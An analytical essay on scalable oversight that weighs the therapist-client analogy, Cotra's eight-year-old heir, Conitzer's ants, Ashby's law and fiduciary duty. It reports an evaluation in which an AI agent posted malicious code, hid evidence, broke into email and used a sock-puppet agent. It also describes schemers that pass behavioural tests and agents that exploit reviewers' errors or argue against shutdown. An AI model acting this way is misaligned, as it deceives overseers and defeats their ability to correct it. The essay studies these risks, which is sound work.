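# Can a less capable overseer direct a more capable agent? The question and the analogy with therapy

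## What it means to direct an agent more capable than oneself

To direct an agent is to set its aims, judge its work, and correct or stop it when the work goes wrong. People often direct agents who know more than they do, such as when a homeowner hires a structural engineer or a minister with no training in economics runs a finance ministry. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also outperform most people at some kinds of work, and people still have to tell those systems what to do and decide whether they have done it.

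The *agent* is the party that does the work. The *overseer* sets aims for the agent, judges its work and can correct or stop it. The *principal* is the party whose interests the agent ought to serve. The overseer and principal are often the same person, as with the homeowner, but they can be different people. When a safety officer supervises a hospital's diagnostic software, the officer is the overseer and the patients are the principals.

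*AI alignment* is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their principals want. Its researchers call the problem of the weaker overseer *scalable oversight*. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines this as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists it among the harder problems in controlling AI and cautions that the main techniques proposed so far might not scale to superhuman systems.

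In psychotherapy, the helper does not obviously need to be cleverer than the person being helped. A therapist of ordinary intelligence may help a brilliant physicist. But the physicist relies on the therapist's professional training, which he has no good way to assess. In the comparison with AI, the less capable party could therefore correspond to either the therapist or the client.

### Capability is a profile

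*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). It proposes giving an AI system and a broad sample of adults the same tests of each faculty and recording the percentage of people the system beats. The result is a profile of ten scores rather than a position on a single scale, and a system near the top of the human range on one faculty may fall below the median on another.

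AI systems have such uneven capabilities that researchers call their profiles "jagged". In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems and found larger differences between capabilities than between model families. They note that large language models have a far greater breadth of factual knowledge than any single person, but that their ability to perceive and act in a visually cluttered environment remains fragile. An overseer can fairly safely assume that a human colleague who can do a hard task can also do a closely related easier one. That assumption is not safe with an AI system, and people are poor at predicting where these systems will struggle. Prunty and colleagues even argue that a weaker system that fails predictably is easier to put to work than a stronger one that fails unpredictably,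 because the overseer knows where to look for failures.

For the purposes of oversight, it helps to look at gaps in knowledge, reasoning, speed and attention separately.

A gap in *knowledge* concerns facts and methods. The agent may know far more about the subject while the overseer knows more about the situation, such as what the building is for, what the client can afford, and what the board decided last spring. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes a similar gap in the AI systems of its time, which could not learn continually and so had to relearn the context in every interaction.

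A gap in *reasoning* is a difference in what the overseer and the agent can work out from the same facts. An overseer who reasons less well than the agent may have every relevant document and still not understand why a plan works, or notice that it doesn't.

Burnell and colleagues measure *speed* separately from their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware as well as thought. An overseer could match the agent in knowledge and reasoning and still fall behind, because the agent has taken a hundred more actions while the overseer is studying the first.

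*Attention* is how much someone can watch, and for how long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI agents producing more activity than people can review. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills the job requires. Records of what the agent did help only partly, since according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) they are long, dense and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Money can narrow this gap more easily than the others, because an organisation can hire more reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts human labour and monitoring tools as part of "oversight capacity", alongside expertise. But extra reviewers add little if nobody available understands the work.

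The *capability gap* is how far the agent exceeds the overseer on the abilities that matter for a given task. The same agent and overseer can therefore have a wide gap on one task and none on another.

In some fields the gap is already large. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for medical diagnosis (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). The hardest part of the test consisted of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes how the researchers turned each published case into a step-by-step encounter. The diagnostician, human or machine, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decides when to commit to an answer. A separate language model holds the case file and releases information in response.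 MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinicians and revises its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these figures and notes that the physicians worked individually and that Microsoft did not test teams of specialists, who might have narrowed the gap on the hardest cases. The simulation also could not measure whether patients would do better. Still, a general physician supervising this system on cases like these would be overseeing something much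 better than themselves at the central task of diagnosis.

The results in AI research are more mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of the agents its own researchers use. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An engineer overseeing such an agent could sensibly leave it alone to check training runs, but would be unwise to do so when it is working on complex inference code.

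### Four acts of direction

"Oversight" covers several activities that require different abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how people at the company can keep these activities while agents take on much of the work. It reports that, as of September 2026, people still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

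**Choosing aims** requires knowing what the principal wants. The overseer usually has the advantage here, since people tend to know their own purposes better than a hired expert does. But the overseer also has to know enough about what is possible to make a coherent request. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, a forum post, illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Even three mutually perpendicular lines are impossible on a flat sheet of paper. The expert explains that nobody can draw such lines, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. The post argues that people who try to outsource intellectual work they could not do themselves tend to make similar requests, and that at best a well-meaning expert ignores the incoherent parts and does what the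 client needs.

**Judging work** requires evidence that would look different if the work were bad, and the ability to read that evidence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, explain that the relevant signs have to be available to the overseer, who then has to notice them and interpret them correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants tested the agents' work and looked over the results but never ran the check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. This last result seems the most worrying, because it means the overseers' confidence gave little warning that they were missing defects.

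**Correcting** an agent requires the overseer to identify what is wrong, convey something about what would be better, and have some means of making the change last. Gaube and colleagues' examples range from a radiologist who rewrites one faulty report to a developer who retrains the whole system after seeing a pattern across many reports. The radiologist needs medical knowledge and the developer needs knowledge of how the system learns, and a hospital may well have one and lack the other. A crude correction can also work. "The total doesn't match the receipts, do it again" requires no accounting skill beyond addition.

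**Stopping** requires the least understanding of the work. A passenger can pull the emergency brake without knowing how to drive a train. The overseer needs authority, access to the brake, and enough warning to reach it, so a gap in speed matters most here. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that kill switches and rollbacks, the traditional emergency tools, may not be effective against AI agents that act at superhuman speed, and that undoing the damage may be impossible once an agent has taken an irreversible action. Stopping also depends on whether the agent allows it, which AI researchers discuss as *corrigibility*.

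An overseer may be good at some of these acts and bad at others. The homeowner can choose the aims for an extension and stop the work with a phone call, but cannot check the load calculations. Whether that is enough depends on the engineer and on whether anyone else checks the calculations.

### What counts as useful direction

An overseer can be busy, conscientious and formally in charge without improving anything. Direction is *useful* when it gives the principal a better result than both leaving the agent alone and not using the agent at all. It can be better than one of these alternatives but not the other.

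The Microsoft figures can serve as an illustration, though the study tested the system and the physicians separately, not one supervising the other. Suppose the system diagnoses 100 hard cases and gets 83 right. A physician reviews every diagnosis, corrects 5 of the 17 wrong ones, and mistakenly overrules 8 of the right ones. The final score is 83 + 5 − 8 = 80, which is far better than the 36 the physician might manage without the system but worse than the 83 the system would have scored alone. If the physician had corrected 5 and spoiled only 2, the score would have been 86, better than either alone. The physician can therefore improve on the system without being the better diagnostician overall, as long as they correct more errors than they introduce. Doing that is a different skill from diagnosing well overall, and perhaps a rarer one.

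The second comparison matters most when the agent is untrustworthy. For example, a family might have savings of 100 and a dishonest investment manager who earns them 8 a year and steals 20. Without oversight, they have 88 after a year. If a watchful relative prevents half the theft, they have 98. The relative has helped, but the family would still have been better off leaving the money uninvested and keeping all 100.

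In a 2022 Anthropic experiment, people working with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working unaided. Participants could question the assistant through chat as they answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that they took under a time limit. The models were far weaker than today's, and the result has not held generally. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have found that the benefits of such teamwork depend heavily on the task. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for cases where the pair outperforms either party alone, and they treat it as the most demanding way in which oversight can be effective. They also warn that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases.

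The time and effort that oversight takes also matter. An overseer who redoes every piece of work will catch many mistakes but lose most of the benefit of delegating it.

### Capability gaps and aim gaps

So far, all the agents' errors except the investment manager's could have been honest. The *aim gap* is the difference between what the agent pursues and what the principal wants, and it can vary independently of the capability gap. A devoted surgeon is much more capable than the patient, but their aims hardly differ. A shop assistant who steals from the till has different aims from the shopkeeper but may be no more capable. Burnell and colleagues also treat an AI system's "propensities", what it tends to do, as a separate subject from what it can do.

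*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between mistakes and misalignment. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes a blackout because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In its example of misalignment, a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although the system knows they are wrong. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so misalignment also includes a system whose training has led it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. A system can therefore have an aim gap without intending to deceive.

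The two gaps make each other worse. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap widens, especially at the scale and speed of machines. One reason is that the overseer becomes less able to tell a mistake from a misaligned act. A patient who reads a wrong diagnosis, for example, cannot tell whether the doctor was mistaken or had a reason to mislead. But mistakes and misalignment need different remedies. Shah and colleagues list improving the AI's capabilities among the ways to reduce mistakes, and this is right for the grid operator, since a system that knew about the faulty line would not have overloaded it. Making an agent with the wrong aims more capable, however, could make its wrong answers more convincing.

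## The argument that oversight by the less capable must fail

Some AI researchers think that a wide enough capability gap defeats oversight, however careful the overseer is. Their argument comes in many versions, most of which have roughly this shape:

1. To direct an agent, the overseer has to judge its work.
2. To judge work, the overseer needs ability close to the agent's.
3. An agent that can predict its judge can exploit the judge's errors.
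4. Therefore, beyond some capability gap, the overseer directs the agent in name only.

Some rulers have directed their officials only in name. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks kept the throne while their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, ran the kingdom. In 751 one of these mayors, Pippin the Short, took the crown.

Whether directing requires judging depends mostly on what "directing" means. The other two premises are empirical. Researchers can measure how much ability it takes to judge a given kind of work, and they can test whether agents exploit their judges' errors. Someone who accepts all three premises still needs evidence about how large a gap in ability makes oversight fail.

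### Directing without judging

An overseer who cannot tell good work from bad has no basis for choosing what to correct. Stopping an agent takes less understanding, but Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, doubts that even a kill switch solves the problem. When Zhao (2025) asked him about safeguards in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he described a person in charge of the switch and a much cleverer AI that can only talk. The AI says that switching it off would cut the electricity and leave people to starve, so the person leaves it running. If the AI runs the power grid, the warning might be true, and the person has to decide whether to believe an AI that understands the matter better than they do.

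But an overseer can often judge results without judging the work. A patient who knows nothing about surgical technique still knows whether the knee hurts. A fixed rule can also replace judgement, as when a factory tells operators to stop the press whenever the guard is open, no matter what anyone says to them. So the premise seems right only in the weaker form that the overseer needs some sign that things are going badly. Results can provide that sign if they arrive soon, are hard to fake, and leave time to repair the damage. The results of a knee operation meet these conditions fairly well, while those of a pension plan that pays out in forty years do not.

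### Judging work beyond one's own ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, holds that people cannot tell whether the plans of an AI much smarter than themselves will have good consequences by inspecting them. He argues that a powerful AI searches through options no person would think of, so its overseers cannot check the possibilities it considered. Its plans also take effect in a world that people only partly understand, and people want those plans because the AI has worked out something they haven't. In his view, an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than people in that domain.

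Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for one and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody then knew. He thinks people understand their own minds about as poorly, so a superintelligence could manipulate an overseer by a method the overseer would not understand even after seeing it laid out.

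The usual objection is that checking work is often easier than doing it. The air conditioner example supports a different objection, that an overseer can sometimes test a plan without being able to predict its result. The thirteenth-century reader could not have predicted the cold air, but could have turned the machine on and felt it. Yudkowsky answers that some plans allow no such trial. He means plans powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, and he expects the first serious failure with an AI capable of such a plan to kill everyone.

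Some of Yudkowsky's critics reply that developers can gradually raise the stakes and the AI's autonomy, using each generation of systems to help supervise the next. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would have time, since a less careful company could build an uncontrolled system a few months later. Much of this disagreement is about whether overseers will mostly face work they can try out on a small scale. People can do this with the great majority of the work they delegate today, but that does not refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about much more capable systems.

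### Predicting the judge

Even a reviewer who rarely makes mistakes can be easy to exploit. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one bad plan in every thousand. An agent that submits bad plans blindly gets one through for every 999 the reviewer catches. An agent that can predict the reviewer's verdicts exactly can privately consider ten thousand bad plans, find the ten or so that would pass, and submit only those. The reviewer is as careful as before but now approves every bad plan it receives.

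Training can have a similar effect without such scheming, because it strengthens whatever behaviour human raters approve, including behaviour they approve by mistake. Yudkowsky stresses that these mistakes follow patterns. Random mistakes would tend to average out over many ratings, but when mistakes follow patterns, a system that learns to predict ratings accurately also learns where people go wrong.

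Some evidence suggests that AI agents will deceive people who stand in their way. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example from a lecture by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, in order to complete a challenge. It then hid the evidence from the code's maintainer. It also broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and helped persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. This shows an agent choosing to deceive a human reviewer, but people found out what it had done, so it doesn't show that overseers cannot catch such an agent.

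The premise has two weak points. Overseers can make themselves harder to predict. If an auditor picks receipts at random, a dishonest clerk can't tell which ones to forge carefully. Also, an agent that can exploit a judge may not do so. A devoted surgeon could easily fool a patient but has no wish to. So the conclusion also requires an aim gap, or a history of training that rewarded the agent for fooling its judges, and the three premises include neither. Hinton seems to agree. He told Zhao that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, and that the task is to make it not want to.

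### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, can look like a proof that the weaker party must lose control. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published the *law of requisite variety* in the 1950s. It concerns a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady by responding to disturbances. Suppose that any single response leads to different outcomes when the disturbances are different. Then:

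number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

For example, suppose the wind may push a ship 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees off course, and the helmsman can steer back by 0, 2 or 4 degrees. The helmsman sees how far the ship has drifted and picks the best correction. If the ship drifts 3 degrees, a correction of 2 leaves an error of 1. With six drifts and three corrections, there must be at least 6 ÷ 3 = 2 different outcomes. The helmsman achieves this minimum, because the ship always ends up either on course or one degree off. To keep the ship on course in every wind, the helmsman would need six corrections.

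The law does imply that an overseer with ten remedies cannot correct a million harmful actions if each needs a different remedy. But the law concerns the number of available responses and has nothing to do with intelligence. It also doesn't specify how precise the control has to be, and if the captain doesn't mind being a degree off course, three corrections are enough.

The law does not limit an overseer who stops an agent before it acts, because nothing happens whatever the agent had planned. One response can therefore deal with a million plans, provided that the stop works and the overseer can do without the results. An overseer can also add responses by using tools or hiring staff.

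I think the more important limit, on Ashby's own terms, is that the regulator and the party who sets the target can be different. A captain can choose a heading and leave an autopilot to make thousands of small corrections, so only the autopilot needs the variety. A capable agent that shares the principal's aims is like the autopilot. One with opposing aims is more like the wind, except that it can also anticipate the corrections.

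### Hinton's search for precedents

Hinton has repeatedly asked where a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. In the November 2026 lectures that Field covered, he warned that nature offers few examples, and compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. The one exception he allows is a baby controlling its mother. He told Zhao that evolution did a great deal to make this possible. The mother cannot bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for looking after the baby, and she genuinely cares about it.

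Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, describes Hinton's proposal that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". Hinton expects that a system with such instincts would not choose to stop caring, even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would not. But he does not find the comparison entirely reassuring. The Spectator Australia quotes him as saying that the intelligence gap between mother and baby is smaller than the one he expects between people and AI.

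The baby also may not control much. Crying gets it fed, and the baby is the best authority on whether it is still hungry. But a mother has her baby vaccinated despite the crying, because she understands something about disease that the baby does not. The baby does very little directing, yet it benefits greatly from an agent whose work it cannot judge. Hinton's exception therefore does little to weaken the numbered argument, but it suggests that a principal can do well even where the argument holds.

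A forum post, *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, makes the same comparison with an older child. It favors picturing a superintelligence as a parent because good parents put their children first, let them make small mistakes safely, and withdraw support as they become more competent. It rejects the more familiar picture of AI as humanity's child, which makes it seem inevitable that AI will replace people. But children usually catch up with their parents. A parent can hand over decisions to an eighteen-year-old daughter because she can make them by then, and nobody knows whether people would ever reach that point with a superintelligence.

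Hinton's critics think he has overlooked obvious precedents. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025) is a pair of letters to the *Guardian*. In one, George Burt cites slavery and political oppression, and argues that differences in intelligence between oppressors and oppressed have no bearing on whether oppression succeeds. In the other, Rachel Withers points to unintelligent things that regulate human behaviour, such as coronaviruses. Futurism quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that political, business and military leaders often have staff and advisers who are smarter than they are.

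These cases show that intelligence alone does not decide who is in charge. But the rulers in them usually have other sources of power. Slaveholders had weapons, patrols and courts. A minister can dismiss a brilliant adviser, and the police, the courts and the rest of the government will treat the dismissal as final. The adviser is also only one person and needs the salary. The gap in intelligence is also small by the standards of this debate. Hinton made this point to Zhao about Donald Trump, whom he described as not much less intelligent than normal people. The coronavirus changed what people did without giving them any goals, and much of what they did in response was meant to fight it.

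Besides citing precedent, LeCun expects people to design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member", The Decoder reports. He and Hinton therefore agree that people would have to build the right motives into the machine, but they disagree about which motives those are and how hard it will be. Examples from nature can't settle this, because evolution, not the baby, shaped the mother's instincts.

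### The eight-year-old heir

In a thought experiment published in 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagined someone trying to pick an agent with the right motives while knowing far less than the candidates. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child has to hire an adult to run the company, invest the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where the child goes to school. The child must judge the candidates without CVs or references, using only whatever interview or work trial an eight-year-old can devise.

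The money attracts three types of candidate. *Saints* want to look after the child's long-term interests. *Sycophants* want to please the child or follow instructions to the letter, regardless of the long-term consequences. *Schemers* want the company for themselves.

The child could ask each candidate to explain their strategy and choose the most convincing explanation, but an eight-year-old can't tell which business strategies are good. The child could look for someone who makes decisions the way the child would, but might then get a sycophant who runs the company as an eight-year-old would and bankrupts it. Or the child could give each candidate a trial period and pick the one who brought in the most money or happiness. A schemer would pass that test by behaving perfectly until the job was secure.

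Cotra compares this hiring process to training a neural network. Training adjusts the network until it scores well, and developers judge it mainly by how it behaves. If two networks behave identically in training, developers cannot tell from the scores which one they have. She illustrates this with invented objects called thneebs. Suppose every thneeb in training has the same shape and is red. A network that has learned to recognise thneebs by shape and one that has learned to recognise them by colour will both score perfectly, and their answers will differ only when someone shows them a thneeb of another colour. People tend to assume that shape defines a thneeb, but researchers have found that neural networks usually rely on colour. A saint and a schemer could likewise behave the same way until the schemer no longer needed anyone's approval.

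Sycophants can do harm even earlier. Cotra imagines an AI financial adviser that earns approval when its customers make money, and learns to invest their money in Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. Punishing it once the schemes collapse might teach it to be honest or to hide the next scheme better.

The child's position is so bad partly because Cotra leaves out the trustees, auditors and court that a real eight-year-old with a fortune would have. These would be adults who could understand what the chief executive was doing. Leaving them out makes sense if AI systems come to outperform everyone, since no human could then play the same part, but it makes less sense if other AI systems could play it.

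In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, who published Cotra's piece on his blog, suggests three ways to improve the child's chances. The child might be able to read minds, which corresponds to researchers examining the inner workings of a neural network. The child might limit what the new hire knows or is allowed to do. Or the candidates might criticise one another, so that the child only has to check basic facts. Karnofsky expects AI systems without such limits to be more powerful eventually, so he thinks a lot depends on whether developers are willing to hold back.

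Cotra reports that pessimists also doubt mutual criticism would help, because they expect most of the candidates to be schemers, who would gain more by cooperating than by reporting each other to the child. Optimists doubt that AI systems will have long-term goals of this sort. They also expect that rewarding an AI for honest answers where people can check them will probably make it honest where they can't. Cotra notes that most people's arguments on these questions rely heavily on intuitions that are hard to put into words. Her story gives good reason to distrust behavioural tests by a much weaker judge, but it isn't evidence about how many of the applicants are saints.

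### Humans in the service of ants

Suppose the child does find a saint. Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a large enough gap in capability would still cause trouble, because the overseer might not be able to say anything useful about what it wants. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it, and tells the story in seven short "memoirs" by the humans.

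In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and devotedly spear anteaters. Then the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant could have asked them to, so they keep building bridges while the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans have more freedom and a strong desire to kill anteaters, so they set up enormous anteater farms, release the animals next to the colonies and enjoy spearing them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and could not understand it even if someone explained it.

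Restricting the humans to safer behaviour creates other problems. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain a fungal infection to them. Humans who may only take actions that ants would recognise can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal. In another memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, on a scale the ants cannot comprehend.

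The last memoir comes closest to good service. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would want some ants to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, since an ant that understood the question would be a very different creature. The Council may instead be deciding what it thinks is good for ants.

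Conitzer raises a different problem from the one in the numbered argument, where the overseer fails at judging and the agent takes advantage. He assumes that the humans are obedient and asks whether the ants can choose aims, which is usually the part of direction that a less capable overseer does best. He answers that they can, but only for matters they have concepts for.

People have general language, which the ants lack. A person who has never heard of a fungus can still ask a doctor to stop whatever is killing the children, and can learn about fungi afterwards. Such broad requests still need the Council to interpret them, but they give it far more information. People can also use ideas they find hard to grasp. Conitzer suggests that quantum physics may lie near the limit of human comprehension, since a century of work has not produced a good intuitive understanding of it, but engineers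 still use it to design computer chips.

Conitzer doesn't conclude that aligning very capable AI is hopeless. He thinks researchers may have a more modest kind of AI in mind, and he considers several versions. In one, AI might surpass people at everything but only by a little, so that people could still follow what it was doing with enough effort and help. He finds it hard to be confident in this, given how recently humans evolved. He thinks it more realistic that AI will be vastly better than people at some things and worse at others, which would fit the uneven abilities of today's systems.

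Alternatively, an AI might far exceed people intellectually and still have no access to what it is like to be a person. People would then know something the AI could not work out alone, and would need a way to convey it. Conitzer warns that simply asking them would not always work. An ant knows what it is like to be an ant, but that doesn't help it say how it would feel about a trip on a spaceship.

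## How the therapist-client analogy works, in both directions

Conitzer's ants could not tell their human servants what would be good for the ants. People starting psychotherapy often have a milder version of this problem. A client may know only that she is miserable at work and has stopped sleeping, and may need several sessions to work out what she wants to change. She knows her own life, and her therapist has seen many people with similar troubles. If therapy is a model for directing a more capable AI, the human has a very different job as the therapist than as the client.

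### The human as therapist

Suppose a mathematician is convinced that her colleagues think she is a fraud. Her therapist can't follow her work. He asks what happened at her last seminar, what else might explain the silence after her talk, and how she would judge a colleague whose talk went the same way. They agree that before the next session she will ask two people who were in the audience what they thought. She does nearly all of the reasoning and talks to the audience members herself. The therapist contributes an outside view, some questions, and a session a week later where she reports what she found.

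A manager who can't read code could treat a programming agent similarly. The manager can ask what would show that the agent's plan was failing, have the agent run that test, and refuse to let it continue until the results are in. The overseers in *Looks Fine to Me* might have caught more defects by asking this, since they never ran the check that could have revealed them. But the manager still relies on the agent to be honest in proposing the test and reporting the result.

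*Towards Healthy AI* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of the idea that an AI system could be the client. In the paper's SafeguardGPT framework, a chatbot drafts a reply to a user and discusses it with a "therapist" before sending it. A "critic" reviews past conversations for safety and quality. A human moderator can pause the session and question the chatbot privately.

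The therapist in this framework is normally another language model, and the system can run without the moderator. Lin and colleagues want to correct manipulative behaviour, and they don't argue that a weak therapist could help a stronger client. They caution that chatbots may lack the human capacity for introspection, which would make a therapist's questions much less useful.

### The human as client

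In the reverse arrangement, the AI is the expert. A therapy client can't tell whether the therapist is using a sound technique, but he can say what he wants from treatment, report whether his panic attacks are less frequent, and stop going. Licensing boards, professional codes and the therapist's colleagues provide some of the checks he can't. Much everyday use of AI is similar, but mostly without the boards and codes. People ask for something and see whether the result seems to help, with little idea how the system produced it.

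Proposals for getting AI systems to solve alignment have progressed from training one model on the task to having several copies work on it together. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* objects that they all try to improve the expert, when the main bottleneck is a client who doesn't know what to ask for. A good therapist can help with that, because working out what the client wants is part of the treatment. But the client then depends on the therapist even for her own goals, so it matters a great deal whose interests the therapist serves.

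The law deals with this kind of dependence through *fiduciary duty*, an obligation to act in the interests of someone who relies on you and whom you could easily exploit. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the example of a physician who could sell a patient costly and useless treatments because the patient can't tell that they are useless. A fiduciary may make honest mistakes, but may not profit at the client's expense without the client's consent. Erickson would extend this standard to conversational AI. If a company had taken money from payday lenders, for example, its chatbot would have to disclose this when a user asked about small-business loans.

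Proposals differ on who would owe the duty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a duty of loyalty that would govern the discretion of AI agents themselves. It also suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duty on the developer, who controls how an assistant behaves and can change it after users have come to rely on it. Erickson likewise argues that even if a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty, the companies behind it can. Placing the duty on companies seems more workable, since a court can make them pay damages.

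Lange derives four duties for developers whose assistants people use over long periods:

- *Loyalty* forbids developers to put their interest in keeping users engaged ahead of the users' own interests.
- *Care* requires competent decisions, and also requires developers to look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice.
- *Good faith* limits the purposes for which developers may change a system that people rely on.
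- *Candour* requires developers to tell users about important changes.

A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. In Lange's example, a trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the business succeeds. This helps a weaker overseer, because a client who lacks the financial skill to show that an investment was unwise may still be able to use bank records to show that the adviser had a stake in it.

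Fiduciary law's remedy for conflicts of interest is harder to apply to AI. It requires people to remove a conflict if they can, to keep it from affecting their judgement if they can't, and to stop the activity if they can do neither. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but Lange argues that when a developer trains an assistant to keep people engaged, the conflict is part of what the training optimises and is hard to separate out with current methods.

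Lange also thinks the freedom to leave does little to protect users. They can't see the developer's training data or evaluations, so they may not know they have a reason to leave, and the personal history they share with the system over time makes leaving harder. Critics of similar proposals doubt that anyone could enforce fiduciary duties across huge numbers of users, and fear that the label would displace stronger regulation.

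A company that fully complied with its fiduciary duty could still unknowingly build an AI system that had learned the wrong aims. The duty of care would oblige the company to investigate, but it wouldn't supply a method for finding out. Fiduciary duty mainly narrows the gap between the aims of developers and users, and does much less about any gap between the aims of developers and their AI systems.

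### The human as clinical supervisor

Other clinicians oversee therapists through *clinical supervision*, in which a therapist describes sessions or plays recordings of them, reflects on them and receives feedback. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) lists its purposes as quality control, developing skills, and helping therapists practise effectively. If a person supervised an AI therapist this way, the overseer, the agent and the principal would be three different parties, since the principal would be the patient.

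*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes supervision as a model for AI in healthcare. It notes that society makes human therapists safe in three ways: professional codes state the values, training instils them, and supervision catches departures from them. The paper calls for developers to do the equivalent for AI and to give regulators evidence for each part.

According to Williams and colleagues, even the most capable clinicians need supervision, because ability cannot fully replace outside observation. Therapists can drift from good practice without noticing. Similarly, a chatbot might make a user more dependent over several months without sending any message that a safety filter would flag. A supervisor who reviewed all the conversations might see the pattern, even if they could not have conducted any of them better. However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge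 that the science needed to assess such systems is still immature. They also warn that alignment may end up supervising itself when developers use AI models to judge other models during training and the same commercial incentives shaped both.

Research on supervision offers little evidence on whether a weaker overseer can manage a stronger agent. Schreyer and colleagues note that the supervisor is generally a senior professional. The supervised therapists averaged about five years' experience in the 11 studies that reported it.

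The benefits to patients are also uncertain. Across nine comparisons, supervision reduced patients' symptoms by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than the alternative, but the result was not statistically significant. Compared with passive control groups, supervision improved therapists' competence and their working relationship with patients by about one standard deviation each, though these estimates rest on only three and four comparisons, respectively. The evidence that supervision improves therapists' work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps patients recover.

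Supervisors also have trouble finding out what happened, because recordings are not always feasible or routine and they depend heavily on what therapists tell them. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (Apostol, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 97.2% of trainees had withheld negative feelings about a supervisor from that supervisor, although they had shared about half of these with peers or friends in the field. About 44% had withheld clinical mistakes, such as an incomplete risk assessment. Concern for their professional image was a major reason, and Apostol and colleagues found that rigid, authoritarian supervisors discouraged disclosure further.

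These trainees presumably wanted their patients to get better, as their supervisors did. Agents can therefore hide mistakes from an overseer even when both broadly want the same thing. Some supervisors avoid the problem by watching sessions live and sending advice to a screen that only the therapist can see. An AI company can go further and record everything its system does, but then someone has to review the records.

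The three arrangements give the human different work and different ways to fail:

| | Human as therapist | Human as client | Human as clinical supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's role** | Client who does the work | Expert who gives help | Therapist who treats someone else |
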